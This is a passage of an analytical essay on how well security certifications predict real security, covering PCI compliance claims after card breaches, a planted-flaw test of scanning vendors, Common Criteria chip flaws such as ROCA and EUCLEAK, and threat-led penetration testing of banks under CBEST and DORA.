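Visa responded to the Heartland breach by saying that no company had ever been found compliant at the time it was breached. *Pointer* (Dissent, 2009), a post on a data breach blog, drew attention to criticism of this claim as revisionist history. By Visa's account, Heartland may have complied in April but did not when the intruders arrived.

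This could be true, since a company that stops installing security updates the day after the assessor leaves is soon in violation. But Heartland insisted that it had changed nothing significant between April and May. Visa also declared RBS WorldPay noncompliant, after that processor lost the data of up to 1.5 million cardholders in 2008. RBS WorldPay likewise denied any material change for the worse since its certification, according to ITPro's *Visa says RBS Worldpay and Heartland not PCI compliant*. If the companies were right, either their assessors missed a violation or intruders broke into a compliant system. If Visa was right, either the assessors missed a violation or Heartland's compliance lasted about a month. In all of these cases, a bank could not safely have relied on the April assessment.

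Visa's claim is also hard to refute in practice. Someone would have to examine a company after a breach and find that it had met the whole standard on the day of the intrusion. The version in force in 2018 had 12 requirements with 79 more detailed items, covering everything from firewalls to staff policies. Investigators usually learn how the intruders got in, and the weakness that let them in is likely to violate at least one item. Target said in government filings, only months after its September certification, that it expected investigators to find it noncompliant, because they almost always reach that conclusion after a breach.

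A claim that can be defended in this way after every breach gives a regulator no reason to trust the certificate. A fairer test would be to give independent assessors the records of companies that had breaches and of similar companies that did not, all from before the breaches, without saying which is which. If the assessors find violations equally often in both groups, compliance does not predict which companies will have a breach. The card brands hold many of the records that such a study would need.

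Trustwave's senior vice president, Phillip Smith, offered a different defence. He told a House hearing in 2014 that people wrongly thought PCI was designed as a "catch-all for security", according to an article on the BreachExchange mailing list. His explanation is more believable than Visa's claim, and it undermines that claim. If a company can meet the standard and still be open to attack, some compliant companies should have been breached by now. If none are on record, that would suggest investigators applied the standard more strictly after a breach than assessors had before it.

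### Planted flaws that scanners certified

Rahaman and colleagues found a way to check the quarterly scans without waiting for a breach. They built an online shop called BuggyCart from OpenCart, software that real shops use, and planted 35 flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and a shop must fix 26 of those 29 to pass under the council's rules. The other six flaws concerned how the shop stored card numbers and passwords, which no external scan can check.

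They then ordered scans from six commercial services, four of them approved by the council, as an ordinary customer would. Each service first scanned the shop with all its flaws. The researchers repaired only what the service told them to repair and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed.

| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
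|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two services using the same scanner) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that should have failed. Even the best one left seven flaws that the rules require a shop to fix. The shop still accepted login details over an unencrypted connection, and two of its login forms still sent what visitors typed to the database as commands. The same service had reported a database flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to satisfy it.

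The scanners' detection power, in the terms of the previous section, ranged from 24% to 72% for these planted flaws, but it was much lower for flaws in the shop's own program. The best scanner found two of those eight flaws, and the others found none. Sending more requests did not help much. The scanner shared by two services sent 147,038 requests to the shop and found 17 flaws, while the best one sent 64,033 and found 21.

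All six services did notice that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines. But only two required a repair. The other four listed the flaw as minor and issued the certificate. A regulator who checked only how well the scanners detect flaws would not have discovered this.

The experiment is several years old and covered only six services and one shop. Rahaman and colleagues also concede that some of the planted flaws were hard to find from outside. In their tests, four general website scanners did little better on the flaws that the card scanners had missed. But the difficulty of finding flaws does not excuse a service that finds a serious one and passes the shop anyway.

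The council took the findings to the companies that run the test sites on which scanning vendors must qualify. It told the researchers that it regularly warns vendors or removes them from the approved list after customer complaints, and that it keeps changing the test sites so that vendors cannot prepare for them. Complaints are a poor source of information about lax vendors, because a shop that has passed too easily has little reason to complain.

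### What 1,203 live shops looked like

In May 2019, Rahaman and colleagues also examined 1,203 real websites that accepted card payments. They could not attack these sites as they had attacked their own, so they wrote a tool that made only 17 unobtrusive checks. It found at least one flaw at 94% of the sites. At 86%, it found at least one flaw that should have prevented the site from passing, and at 43% it found two or more such flaws.

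The 86% is a little less alarming than it looks. The most common disqualifying flaw, at 63% of the sites, was loading program code from another company's server without checking that nobody had altered it. Exploiting that flaw takes some work. More dangerous flaws were rarer: 14% of the sites did not redirect visitors from an unencrypted connection to an encrypted one, 9% ran outdated remote-login software with known vulnerabilities, and 5% left a database port open to the internet. Rahaman and colleagues also had to assume that most of the sites had passed their scans, since few shops publish whether they passed. If that assumption is wrong, the banks had let shops trade without proper reports, which is almost as bad.

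These figures weaken Visa's argument further. If most ordinary shops violate the standard at any given time, investigators will find violations at most breached companies, even if compliance doesn't affect the risk. The comparison is rough, because Visa was talking about large processors a decade earlier. Still, finding a violation after a breach is not evidence that the violation caused it.

The questionnaires do not make up for what the scans miss. Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version for merchants. For the rest, the bank relies on the merchant to be honest and to understand its own systems. They found no direct legal penalty for false answers, although a card brand may fine a noncompliant merchant after a breach.

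### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A merchant chooses and pays its own scanning vendor, and in April 2019 the council's list had 97 vendors. A strict vendor's customers have to spend more time and make more repairs, and a customer that keeps failing can switch to another vendor. The bank that relies on the result has no say in the choice. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a vendor might therefore earn more by being lenient.

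The same pressure affects the companies being assessed. Forrester's *Beyond the Heartland Incident* argued that merchants pick the cheapest compliant payment processor, and that cardholders do not choose one. A processor that spends more on security than the audit requires charges higher prices but cannot show its customers the extra security.

Some incentives discourage leniency. The council can remove a lenient vendor from its list, and an assessor may be sued if a client has a notorious breach. Digital Transactions reported that two banks that had issued stolen cards sued both Target and Trustwave for negligence. But breaches are uncommon and often discovered late, whereas losing an annoyed client hurts an assessor immediately. It would help if the bank chose the assessor and the merchant only paid. The council could also send vendors unannounced test shops like BuggyCart, which cost Rahaman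 and colleagues only about $1,200 in scanning fees.

Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other evidence of compliance. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the company in *Delve* of giving customers made-up evidence of tests and board meetings that never took place. The writer also alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without checking. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), DeepDelver is a former Delve client, and the start-up investor Y Combinator has since dropped Delve from its directory.

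The allegations are unproved. Delve's founders deny them and say the posts mix fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. According to Inc., the company attributes the similarity of its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance quotes it as saying "We have never signed an audit report". Delve says independent auditors are responsible for reviewing the evidence.

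That last reply fairly describes how the system is supposed to work, and it shows how much depends on the auditor. A report that would have come out the same whatever the state of the company's controls cannot reveal weak controls, and a regulator cannot recognize such a report by reading it. But the regulator could pick five controls from the report and ask the auditor for the dated records behind them. American accountants also review one another's work, and the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance for reviewers as firms take on more SOC 2 engagements.

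### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Outcome data from a much simpler scheme, Cyber Essentials, does support certification. This British government programme certifies organisations for five basic measures: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself, a board member signs the answers, and a certifier reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Certificates last a year. The scheme is meant to stop common attacks by people with limited skill, and offers no assurance against a determined intruder of the kind that Target faced.

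Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 insurance data in which organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In an October 2024 speech published by the UK government, the minister Feryal Clark gave a newer figure of 92% and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

Organisations that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with, so the data do not prove that certification made them safer. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. A group of fewer than 1% could easily consist of unusually careful organisations. In Pye Tait's survey, certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the measures anyway. If so, the certificate identified organisations that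 were already safe.

Pye Tait suspected that these respondents were overconfident, and there was some evidence for this. Several users said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, found in its first self-assessment that it already met about 90% of the requirements, but the outside assessor for the Plus certificate still found things to fix. The survey also suggests that a more prestigious certificate is no substitute for Cyber Essentials. Of 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five measures.

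Selection alone could explain the 80% difference in claims only if the organisations that chose certification would have been one-fifth as likely to claim even without it. That is a large difference, and it seems more likely that the measures prevented some claims. The insurers could find out more by looking at organisations that had no real choice about certification. In the survey, 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. If claims also fell among those organisations after they were certified, carefulness would be a much weaker explanation.

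How much this matters depends on how a regulator uses the certificate. A regulator deciding which companies to inspect first only needs to know that certified companies have fewer incidents, whatever the reason. To justify requiring every company to get certified, the regulator needs evidence that certification itself reduces incidents, because careless companies would then hold the certificate too.

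## Certified security chips: flaws that laboratory testing missed

The scanning services that passed BuggyCart relied on automatic tools. Laboratories that evaluate security chips are much more thorough, and spend months attacking a single chip, often with access to its source code. These chips hold the secret keys in passports, bank cards and the small USB devices that people use to log in to websites. Manufacturers design them to protect those keys even from a thief who can physically attack the chip. Researchers have nevertheless found serious flaws in chips that passed these evaluations.

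### What the laboratory evaluates

The laboratories follow Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. The manufacturer first chooses the target of evaluation, which is the product or part of a product that the laboratory will examine. It then writes a security target, a document that sets out the product's security functions and how thoroughly the laboratory should check them. Manufacturers usually base this document on a protection profile, a template for one type of product, such as smart cards. After the evaluation, a certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. The process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

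As with a penetration test, the value of a certificate depends largely on the scope of the evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified version of Windows that was evaluated on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. The certificate was genuine but of little use to anyone who had to worry about hostile users.

A product's Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) reflects how thoroughly the laboratory checked it. A separate grade, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and covers the vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. Regulators rely on the top grade. For example, EU rules on digital identity wallets (available in the legal database Lexaris) require an analysis comparable to AVA_VAN level 5 for the hardware that protects a wallet's keys.

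### How evaluators score an attack

Someone with enough time and money can extract the secrets from almost any chip, so evaluators have to judge how much effort an attack takes. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the method. Evaluators give points for six factors. They score five of them twice, once for developing the attack and once for repeating it on another copy of the chip using the attack developer's instructions. The sixth, the use of special samples, counts only towards developing the attack. Special samples are test chips on which the evaluators can bypass some protections or already know the secret keys. The easiest case for each factor earns no points, and the table gives one harder case for each.

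| Factor | Example | Points for developing the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| Expertise | An expert in one field | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Design details known only to certain teams at the manufacturer | 4 | 3 |
| Access | More than 100 sample chips | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | Instruments costing €10,000 to €200,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Special samples | Test chips that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | Not scored |

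Suppose an expert spends six weeks developing an attack, using specialised instruments, a few ordinary chips and public information. That scores 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 points. A competent technician can then repeat the attack in less than a day with the same instruments, which adds 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, for a total of 22. The chip passes only if every attack the evaluators find scores at least the minimum for the grade the manufacturer wants.

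A chip's score can fall even if the chip doesn't change. If the technique becomes routine, so that a technician can adapt it to this chip within a week, development scores only 7 points (2 + 2 + 3) and the total drops to 16.

Much of the scoring relies on estimates. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, and evaluators may stop partway through an attack and estimate how long the rest would have taken. If the manufacturer disputes the score and cannot reach agreement with the evaluators, the certification body decides.

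### What the certificate claims

A certificate at AVA_VAN level 5 covers one version of the chip, used under the conditions in the security target. The certification body is asserting only that, when the evaluation ended, the laboratory knew of no attack on the listed functions that would take less effort than the minimum for level 5. Old slides from CESTI LETI, an evaluation laboratory, give the requirement for what was then the top level as "Resistant to known attacks".

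A chip can have a known flaw and a valid certificate at the same time if exploiting the flaw takes more effort than the certificate covers. Evaluators call this a residual vulnerability. A claim that depends on the attacker's strength is more useful to a regulator than a plain statement that a chip is secure, because the regulator can ask who would want to attack it and what resources they would have. *Attacking smartcards*, a set of university lecture slides by Poll, treats this as the crucial question and warns that ten-year-old cards may be easy to break today.

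The claim can still be wrong if the evaluators overlook an attack or misjudge the resources it requires. They overlooked both of the following flaws, which were in software that Infineon, a large German chip manufacturer, supplied with its security chips.

### ROCA: predictable keys

Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the first flaw, known as ROCA. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sýs and colleagues, 2017) described an error in how Infineon's software made keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. The owner of an RSA key keeps two very large prime numbers secret and publishes their product. The primes should be unpredictable, but Infineon's software chose them according to a pattern, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to try.

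The flaw had been in certified chips since at least 2012 and went unnoticed for about five years. Nemec and colleagues estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. An attacker needed only the public half of a key, without physical access to the device. Recovering the secret half of a 2,048-bit key would take one processor core less than 100 years at worst and half as long on average, so an attacker who rented 1,000 cores could expect to finish in less than three weeks.

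Recognising a weak key is much easier than breaking it and takes an ordinary laptop microseconds. A laboratory could have checked thousands of keys from each chip in less than a second if anyone there had known about the pattern. Without that knowledge, the evaluators had almost no chance of finding the flaw, though a short program that checked for the pattern could have caught it almost every time.

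Estonia's national identity cards used the affected chips. In November 2017 the government suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards, so their owners could not use them online until they updated them. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reported that month that state officials had seen no evidence of identity theft. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released software updates and guidance, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page about the flaw.

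### EUCLEAK: a calculation that took a variable time

The second flaw lasted longer. In September 2024, Roche (2024), of the small French security company NinjaLab, showed in *EUCLEAK* that he could copy a YubiKey 5, a popular login key made by Yubico. When the YubiKey's Infineon chip signed a message, how long one step of the calculation took depended on secret numbers. Roche could time that step by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, and so work out the secret key.

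He estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the faulty software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5, and nearly 30 reviews of smaller changes.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to get hold of the device, open its case and record the chip's emissions for a few minutes. The calculations then take between an hour and a day. The equipment costs about €10,000, although Roche also used an oscilloscope worth about €30,000 that he thinks was unnecessary. If the login also requires a password, the attacker needs that too. The attacker must also reassemble the device and return it before the owner notices, and repeat the measurements for every account. This is roughly the attack that scores 22 points under ENISA's tables in the example above.

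In April 2024, Roche reported the flaw to Infineon, Yubico, and the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, which are also certification bodies. He met both agencies that summer, but his timeline does not mention any decision about the certificates. Yubico had already been planning to replace Infineon's software with its own and did so in May. Infineon had a working fix by late July, but NinjaLab noted at publication that, to its knowledge, the fixed software had not yet passed an evaluation. People who already owned a YubiKey 5 could not install the new software, so their keys will remain vulnerable.

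Roche confirmed the full attack on only two products. He suspects that it works on every Infineon security chip that uses the company's own cryptographic software, possibly including those in some passports, but he did not test any passports, and Infineon neither confirmed nor denied it.

### Why so many evaluations missed it

If each of the 80 evaluations had a 5% chance of finding the EUCLEAK flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would find it was 1 − 0.95^80, or about 98%. All 80 missed it, so either the chance in each evaluation was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were far from independent, or probably both.

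The certificates on Roche's list show little variety. BSI issued all but two of them, and many were renewals. The chip version in the YubiKey 5 alone received five certificates between 2014 and 2022. Repeating a test adds little if the testers think alike, as the earlier example of two teams with the same checklist showed.

The laboratories also shared their field's belief that the standard algorithm used in the faulty step was safe. Roche quotes a 2020 academic paper that called it "considered safe" because there was no known published attack of this kind on it. He believes that his attack was the first. An evaluator who recognised the algorithm in the source code would have had a defensible reason not to examine it further.

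Limited time also helps explain why the evaluators missed the flaw. Roche noticed the odd timing early in 2022, worked on it with long pauses, and closed the project in the summer of 2023 without turning it into an attack. He reopened it in early 2024 and succeeded in March. A laboratory with three months would probably have stopped where Roche first did, with no attack to report. But the deadline is only part of the explanation, because the evaluators could read the source code, while Roche had to spend much of his time reconstructing the algorithm from its emissions.

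Because later evaluations relied on earlier certificates, the error then spread to other products. A bank card consists of a chip and the software that a card maker adds to it. If the chip is already certified, the laboratory does a composite evaluation, relying on the chip's earlier results and concentrating on the new software. ENISA's guide allows evaluators to load special test programs onto the chip, but not to repeat the chip's own evaluation. Reusing the earlier results saves a great deal of money, but it also means that a second laboratory, which might have looked for flaws in different places, is instructed not to re-evaluate the chip.

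*Chain of trust* (2024), which shares authors with *sec-certs*, found that over 10% of all products certified under Common Criteria rely on the security functions of a dozen chips. Some certified products rely on others whose certificates are no longer active. The certificates a regulator sees for 50 products may therefore all depend on the same chip evaluation.

It would make sense to test the most widely shared components differently. Even if each of the 80 evaluations took only a month, together they would amount to more than six years of work. A certification body could set aside a fraction of that time for one team to study the shared software for a year, without a checklist or a requirement to test every other function.

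### The case that certification still helped

Defenders of certification can reply that the laboratories had already removed the easier attacks, and EUCLEAK partly supports this. The attacker needs expertise, equipment and the device itself. Yubico's advisory made similar points, as Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* reported. Roche thinks a vulnerable security chip is better than none, and he advises people to keep using the affected login keys because they protect against phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords.

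ROCA is harder to defend in this way. The evaluations had made it difficult to attack the chip physically, but an attacker could break the keys without the chip, working from another country on rented computers, with no risk of being caught with a stolen card.

Outsiders also cannot check how many easier attacks the laboratories removed. When evaluators find a flaw, the manufacturer can fix it before the certificate appears, and the public sees only the product that passed. Janovsky and colleagues instead studied publicly known vulnerabilities in certified products. They used a program to match products from 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates with a public vulnerability database. Some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that demanding evaluations help, but simpler products may also meet demanding requirements more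 easily, and researchers may look harder at some kinds of product than others. Only about 90% of the program's matches were correct.

The reply seems right about attackers who have to handle the chip, and it gives a regulator a reason to prefer certified chips. But it does not justify treating level 5 as proof that an attack will be expensive.

### What the EU's new scheme changes

Since February 2025 the EU has run its own version of Common Criteria certification, the EUCC, which replaces its member states' national schemes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2 count as "substantial" assurance and levels 3 to 5 as "high". The regulation bars manufacturers from certifying their own products and requires them to promise that the products they sell as certified are strictly identical to the one the laboratory examined.

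A certificate normally lasts five years at most. That limit would not have exposed EUCLEAK, since the laboratories had been re-evaluating Infineon's chips more often than that. The duties that apply between evaluations are more promising. The manufacturer must watch for reports of vulnerabilities and analyse any that may affect its product, taking into account how much effort an attack would require. If the certificate is likely to be affected, it must report to the certification body or the national authority without undue delay. What happens next depends on the flaw:

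- If the flaw is residual, the certificate can stand, but the manufacturer must keep checking that changed conditions have not made it exploitable.
- If the flaw is exploitable and the manufacturer can repair it, the manufacturer proposes a repair and the certification body reviews the certificate.
- If the flaw is exploitable and beyond repair, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

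The manufacturer must also warn companies whose certified products depend on the flawed one. National authorities share what they learn so that they can ask whether other products have the same problem. After ROCA and EUCLEAK, outsiders had to work out from public documents which other products were affected. But withdrawing a certificate does not recall the passports or login keys already issued.

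The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme that December, also requires a re-evaluation when a product is changed to fix an exploitable vulnerability, because it classifies the fix as a major change. Re-evaluation could delay urgent repairs, so a manufacturer whose update process is certified may release a fix for a critical flaw while the laboratory is still examining it. ENISA must now also publish the security target with each certificate, so a regulator can see what the manufacturer asked the laboratory to check.

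National authorities must check at least 4% of certificates each year. They are supposed to choose by risk, but if they chose 4% at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked within five years.

Most of these duties begin only after someone has found a flaw, and university researchers and a small company found ROCA and EUCLEAK. The scheme provides for fresh attacks on an unchanged product when the threats have changed. But under the European Commission's rules, that work goes to the laboratory that did the previous evaluation, which is to reuse every earlier result that still applies. That laboratory will know the chip well and can work quickly, but it is also the most likely to repeat a mistake from the earlier evaluation.

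## Attack exercises at banks under a financial supervisor

Card merchants choose their own assessors, and chip manufacturers decide in their security targets what a laboratory will check. At large banks in the UK and the EU, the supervisor is much more involved in the testing. It has a say in what the testers attack and which attackers they imitate, and afterwards it receives the findings and the bank's plan to fix the problems.

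Supervisors call these exercises threat-led penetration tests. A red team covertly attacks the bank's live systems, copying the methods of criminals or foreign states with a plausible reason to target the bank.

### From CBEST to the EU rules

The Bank of England runs the UK scheme, CBEST, with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). CBEST had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), one of the yearly reports in which the UK regulators describe what the tests found. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that American regulators have put more weight on tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imagined attack.

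In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a common framework for such tests that national authorities could adopt. The EU then wrote threat-led testing into law with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 26, as reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires the financial firms that authorities select to carry out a test at least every three years, though an authority can ask a particular firm to test more or less often. A technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), sets out the details and closely follows TIBER-EU. The ECB directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, and its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how it tests them.

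### One exercise from start to finish

The authority first decides which firms to test. By default, the standard covers banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, globally or within the EU. It also covers clearing houses, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. The authority can excuse a firm whose importance or technology does not justify a test, and can add firms that are not on the list.

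Once a bank receives its notification, the exercise follows a fixed order.

| Step | Time allowed | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan, contact person and code name | Within 3 months of notification | Validates them |
| Scope | Within 6 months of notification | Approves it |
| Threat intelligence report | Usually about 4 weeks | Approves it |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Approves the plan and gets weekly progress reports |
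| Testers' report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack | Checks that it is complete |
| Defenders' report and joint replay | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack | Checks that the report is complete |
| Summary of findings and remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's accepting both reports | Approves the summary and receives the plan |
| Attestation | No deadline | Issues it |

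To set the scope, the bank lists all its critical or important functions, such as processing payments, and gives a reason for each one it wants to leave out. For the rest, it names the computer systems involved, including those that suppliers run, and proposes "flags", which are objectives for the testers, such as gaining the ability to alter a payment. The bank's management body has to approve the scope before the authority does. Unlike a company that buys an ordinary penetration test, the bank can't leave out its payment server without justifying that to its supervisor.

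An outside company then gathers threat intelligence, meaning information about who might attack the bank and how. It looks for staff passwords, vulnerable software, web addresses that customers could mistake for the bank's own, and anything employees have posted online that could help an attacker. The company uses this information to propose attack scenarios in a report, which must include threats to the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. The bank's control team, a small group of employees who know about the exercise, chooses at least three scenarios, taking the authority's views into account. One of these may be based on a threat that does not exist yet.

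The attack has to stay secret from the bank's security staff. If they notice something, the control team keeps their response from escalating and tries to continue the exercise without revealing it. The team can also suspend the attack if it risks damaging data or disrupting services.

If the testers get stuck and have no reasonable alternative, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, which a real attacker might have spent a year getting. The testers can then examine the inner defences even if the outer ones held. A bank whose testers reach the payment flag only after it gives them an employee's login has better outer defences than a bank whose testers needed no help. Testers have to report every leg-up, so the supervisor can distinguish these cases.

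When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers write down what they tried, including what failed, and the defenders list which of those steps they detected, with supporting log entries. The two sides then replay the attack together. This shows what share of the known attack steps the defenders noticed, which few other tests can measure. The two sides also work jointly on weaknesses the test revealed and, where relevant, on attacks the testers had no time or opportunity to try.

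Finally, the bank writes a remediation plan that gives, for each finding, the root cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible, when they expect to finish, and the risk of doing nothing. If the bank uses all the time it is allowed, a finding from the first week of a 12-week attack will be about 30 weeks old when the plan arrives, even if the authority accepts the reports immediately. The ECB therefore wants the control team to immediately pass on anything that puts the bank in imminent danger.

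The standard does not require the testers to check the repairs. The supervisor can follow up on the repairs, but another threat-led attack on the repaired systems may be three years away.

### Who may carry out the attack

Banks that the EU classes as significant can use only external testers. The bank chooses and pays them, but it cannot sign the contract if the authority thinks they don't meet the requirements. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in this kind of testing and two more testers with at least two years each. In exceptional cases, a bank that cannot find such people may hire others if it manages the added risk.

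Other firms may use their own employees as testers if the authority approves. Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27* sets out further conditions, including a check by the authority that the firm has enough dedicated resources. Internal testers must have worked for the firm, or for its group's technology provider, for the past 12 months. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. The threat intelligence must always come from outside, so a firm cannot both devise the threats and simulate the attacks.

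A firm that uses internal testers must hire external ones every three tests. If it tests once every three years, nine years could pass between external tests, which is a long time to rely on internal testers who may share the defenders' assumptions.

Even outside testers can become too familiar with a bank. The UK regulators strongly encourage banks to change providers between CBEST exercises, and say they will ask those that don't to explain why. This is sensible, because the repeated chip evaluations added little when similar laboratories used similar methods. The EU standard does not mention changing providers.

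### An attestation without a pass or fail

At the end, the authority gives the bank an attestation that the test met the legal requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test. The attestation must include the dates, the functions in scope, any of these the testers did not attack, the suppliers that took part, whether the testers were internal, how many days the attack lasted, and which documents the authority examined.

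The attestation's required contents do not include the flags reached, the vulnerabilities found or the state of the repairs. Suppose testers reach every flag at one bank within three weeks and none at another in twelve. If both banks follow the procedure, both get an attestation, and the two documents could look the same apart from the names and dates. A bank with excellent defences could be refused one, because under the ECB's guide the authority may decide that a test does not qualify if the defenders found out about it in advance.

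One required field is supposed to record whether the bank used an exception in "Article 5(3)" of the standard, but Article 5 has no third paragraph. The drafters probably meant the exception for hiring testers without the usual qualifications. It would be useful for another authority to know whether the bank had used that exception.

An advantage of not grading the test is that a bank that needed to pass would have a reason to hire lenient testers and argue for easy scenarios, much as a merchant may prefer a lenient scanning vendor. The ECB describes the test as both a learning experience for the bank and a supervisory tool, and these aims conflict. The European Commission encourages authorities not to let test managers, the officials who oversee an exercise, supervise the same bank during it. But the bank's regular supervisors still get the results afterwards, and the bank knows this, so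 it has some reason to want few findings.

The attestation is evidence that a qualified team attacked certain functions for a certain number of days, which is more than many companies can show. A regulator needs the summary of findings and the remediation plan to judge how secure the bank was. DORA requires the bank to send both to its own authority along with the attestation. An investor or business customer who sees only the attestation can't tell how well the bank did on the test.

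### What supervisors do with the findings

The ECB team that supervises a bank day to day assesses the results and the remediation plan and takes both into account in its supervision. The UK regulators also look for patterns across banks to help them decide what to concentrate on, according to the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023).

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which the testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. They most often played highly capable state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Many of the weaknesses they exploited were nevertheless ordinary:

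- Some firms had not installed security updates or had set up similar machines inconsistently.
- Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and on shared drives, and administrator accounts had more access than they needed.
- Monitoring tools were so poorly tuned that defenders missed the early stages of the attack.
- Some networks had no effective barrier around critical systems, or between the systems used for developing software and those in live use.
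- Helpdesk staff did little or nothing to check who was calling.

Criminals use the last of these too. In its contribution to the report, the NCSC describes how a group known as Scattered Spider persuades helpdesk staff to reset passwords.

The firms also rated their own ability to collect and use threat intelligence, and their scores beat the targets in all four areas. These scores are compatible with the test results, since a bank can understand the threats it faces and still keep passwords in a spreadsheet. But a supervisor who had only the self-assessments would have had a much more favourable view of the firms' security.

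It is harder to say whether banks are improving. The regulators wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, American Banker reported. This is discouraging after more than a decade of CBEST, but the firms tested differ from year to year, and nobody knows how they would have done without the scheme. The figure of 469 doesn't help much either, because the Bank of England does not say how many tactics failed, how many of the firms had each weakness or how often the testers reached their flags. It would be better to take banks tested more than once and compare the share of attack steps that their defenders detected each time.

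### Criticisms and the supervisors' replies

Threat-led tests take a lot of labour. The smallest permitted team of external testers, working full time for the shortest permitted attack, would spend 36 person-weeks. The intelligence provider needs at least two people for about four weeks, which brings the total to 44 person-weeks before counting the bank's own staff. AFME, a lobby group for large banks and other financial firms, objected that the draft standard's timetable for the attack was too rigid and went beyond what TIBER-EU expected. It also argued that banks should be able to use their in-house experts when outside testers might be scarce, and that the rules could cover too many firms to test at the proposed frequency.

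The European Commission replies in the final standard that experience with TIBER-EU supports a minimum of 12 weeks, because testers need time for every phase of an attack. The bank and the test managers can agree to change the timetable but cannot go below the minimum. The standard also limits compulsory tests to firms where they are justified, which largely answers the worry about numbers. The complaint about in-house experts is weaker for the largest banks, because a mistake there could affect the whole financial system and an outside team is more likely to question what the bank takes for granted.

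Another criticism is that three or four scenarios cover only a small part of what attackers might do. Supervisors respond by choosing scenarios from current intelligence, allowing one about a future threat, and using the joint exercise afterwards to explore some of what the testers could not try. This helps, but the CBEST findings suggest that basic weaknesses can also limit what a test shows. If a team playing a foreign intelligence service finds an administrator's password on a shared drive, it has no need for its more advanced methods, so the bank learns about its passwords but very little about how it would fare against those methods. A cheaper test could have found many of these basic weaknesses first.

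Three years is also a long time between tests. If each monthly update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, as assumed earlier for the customer portal, there is an 84% chance that at least one update will do so before the next test. An authority can order more frequent tests, but the ECB does not count a bank's voluntary tests towards the timing of the compulsory one.

Supervisors do not rely on these tests alone. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest yearly review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of the banks reviewed. *ECB wants top bank CEOs to set out plans* (Hodge, 2026) reports that in August 2026, as AI made new kinds of attack a more pressing concern, the ECB wanted the chief executives of top banks to set out their plans for AI-related cyber risks before the next round of tests. A plan is weaker evidence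 than a test, but a supervisor can ask every bank for one at the same time.

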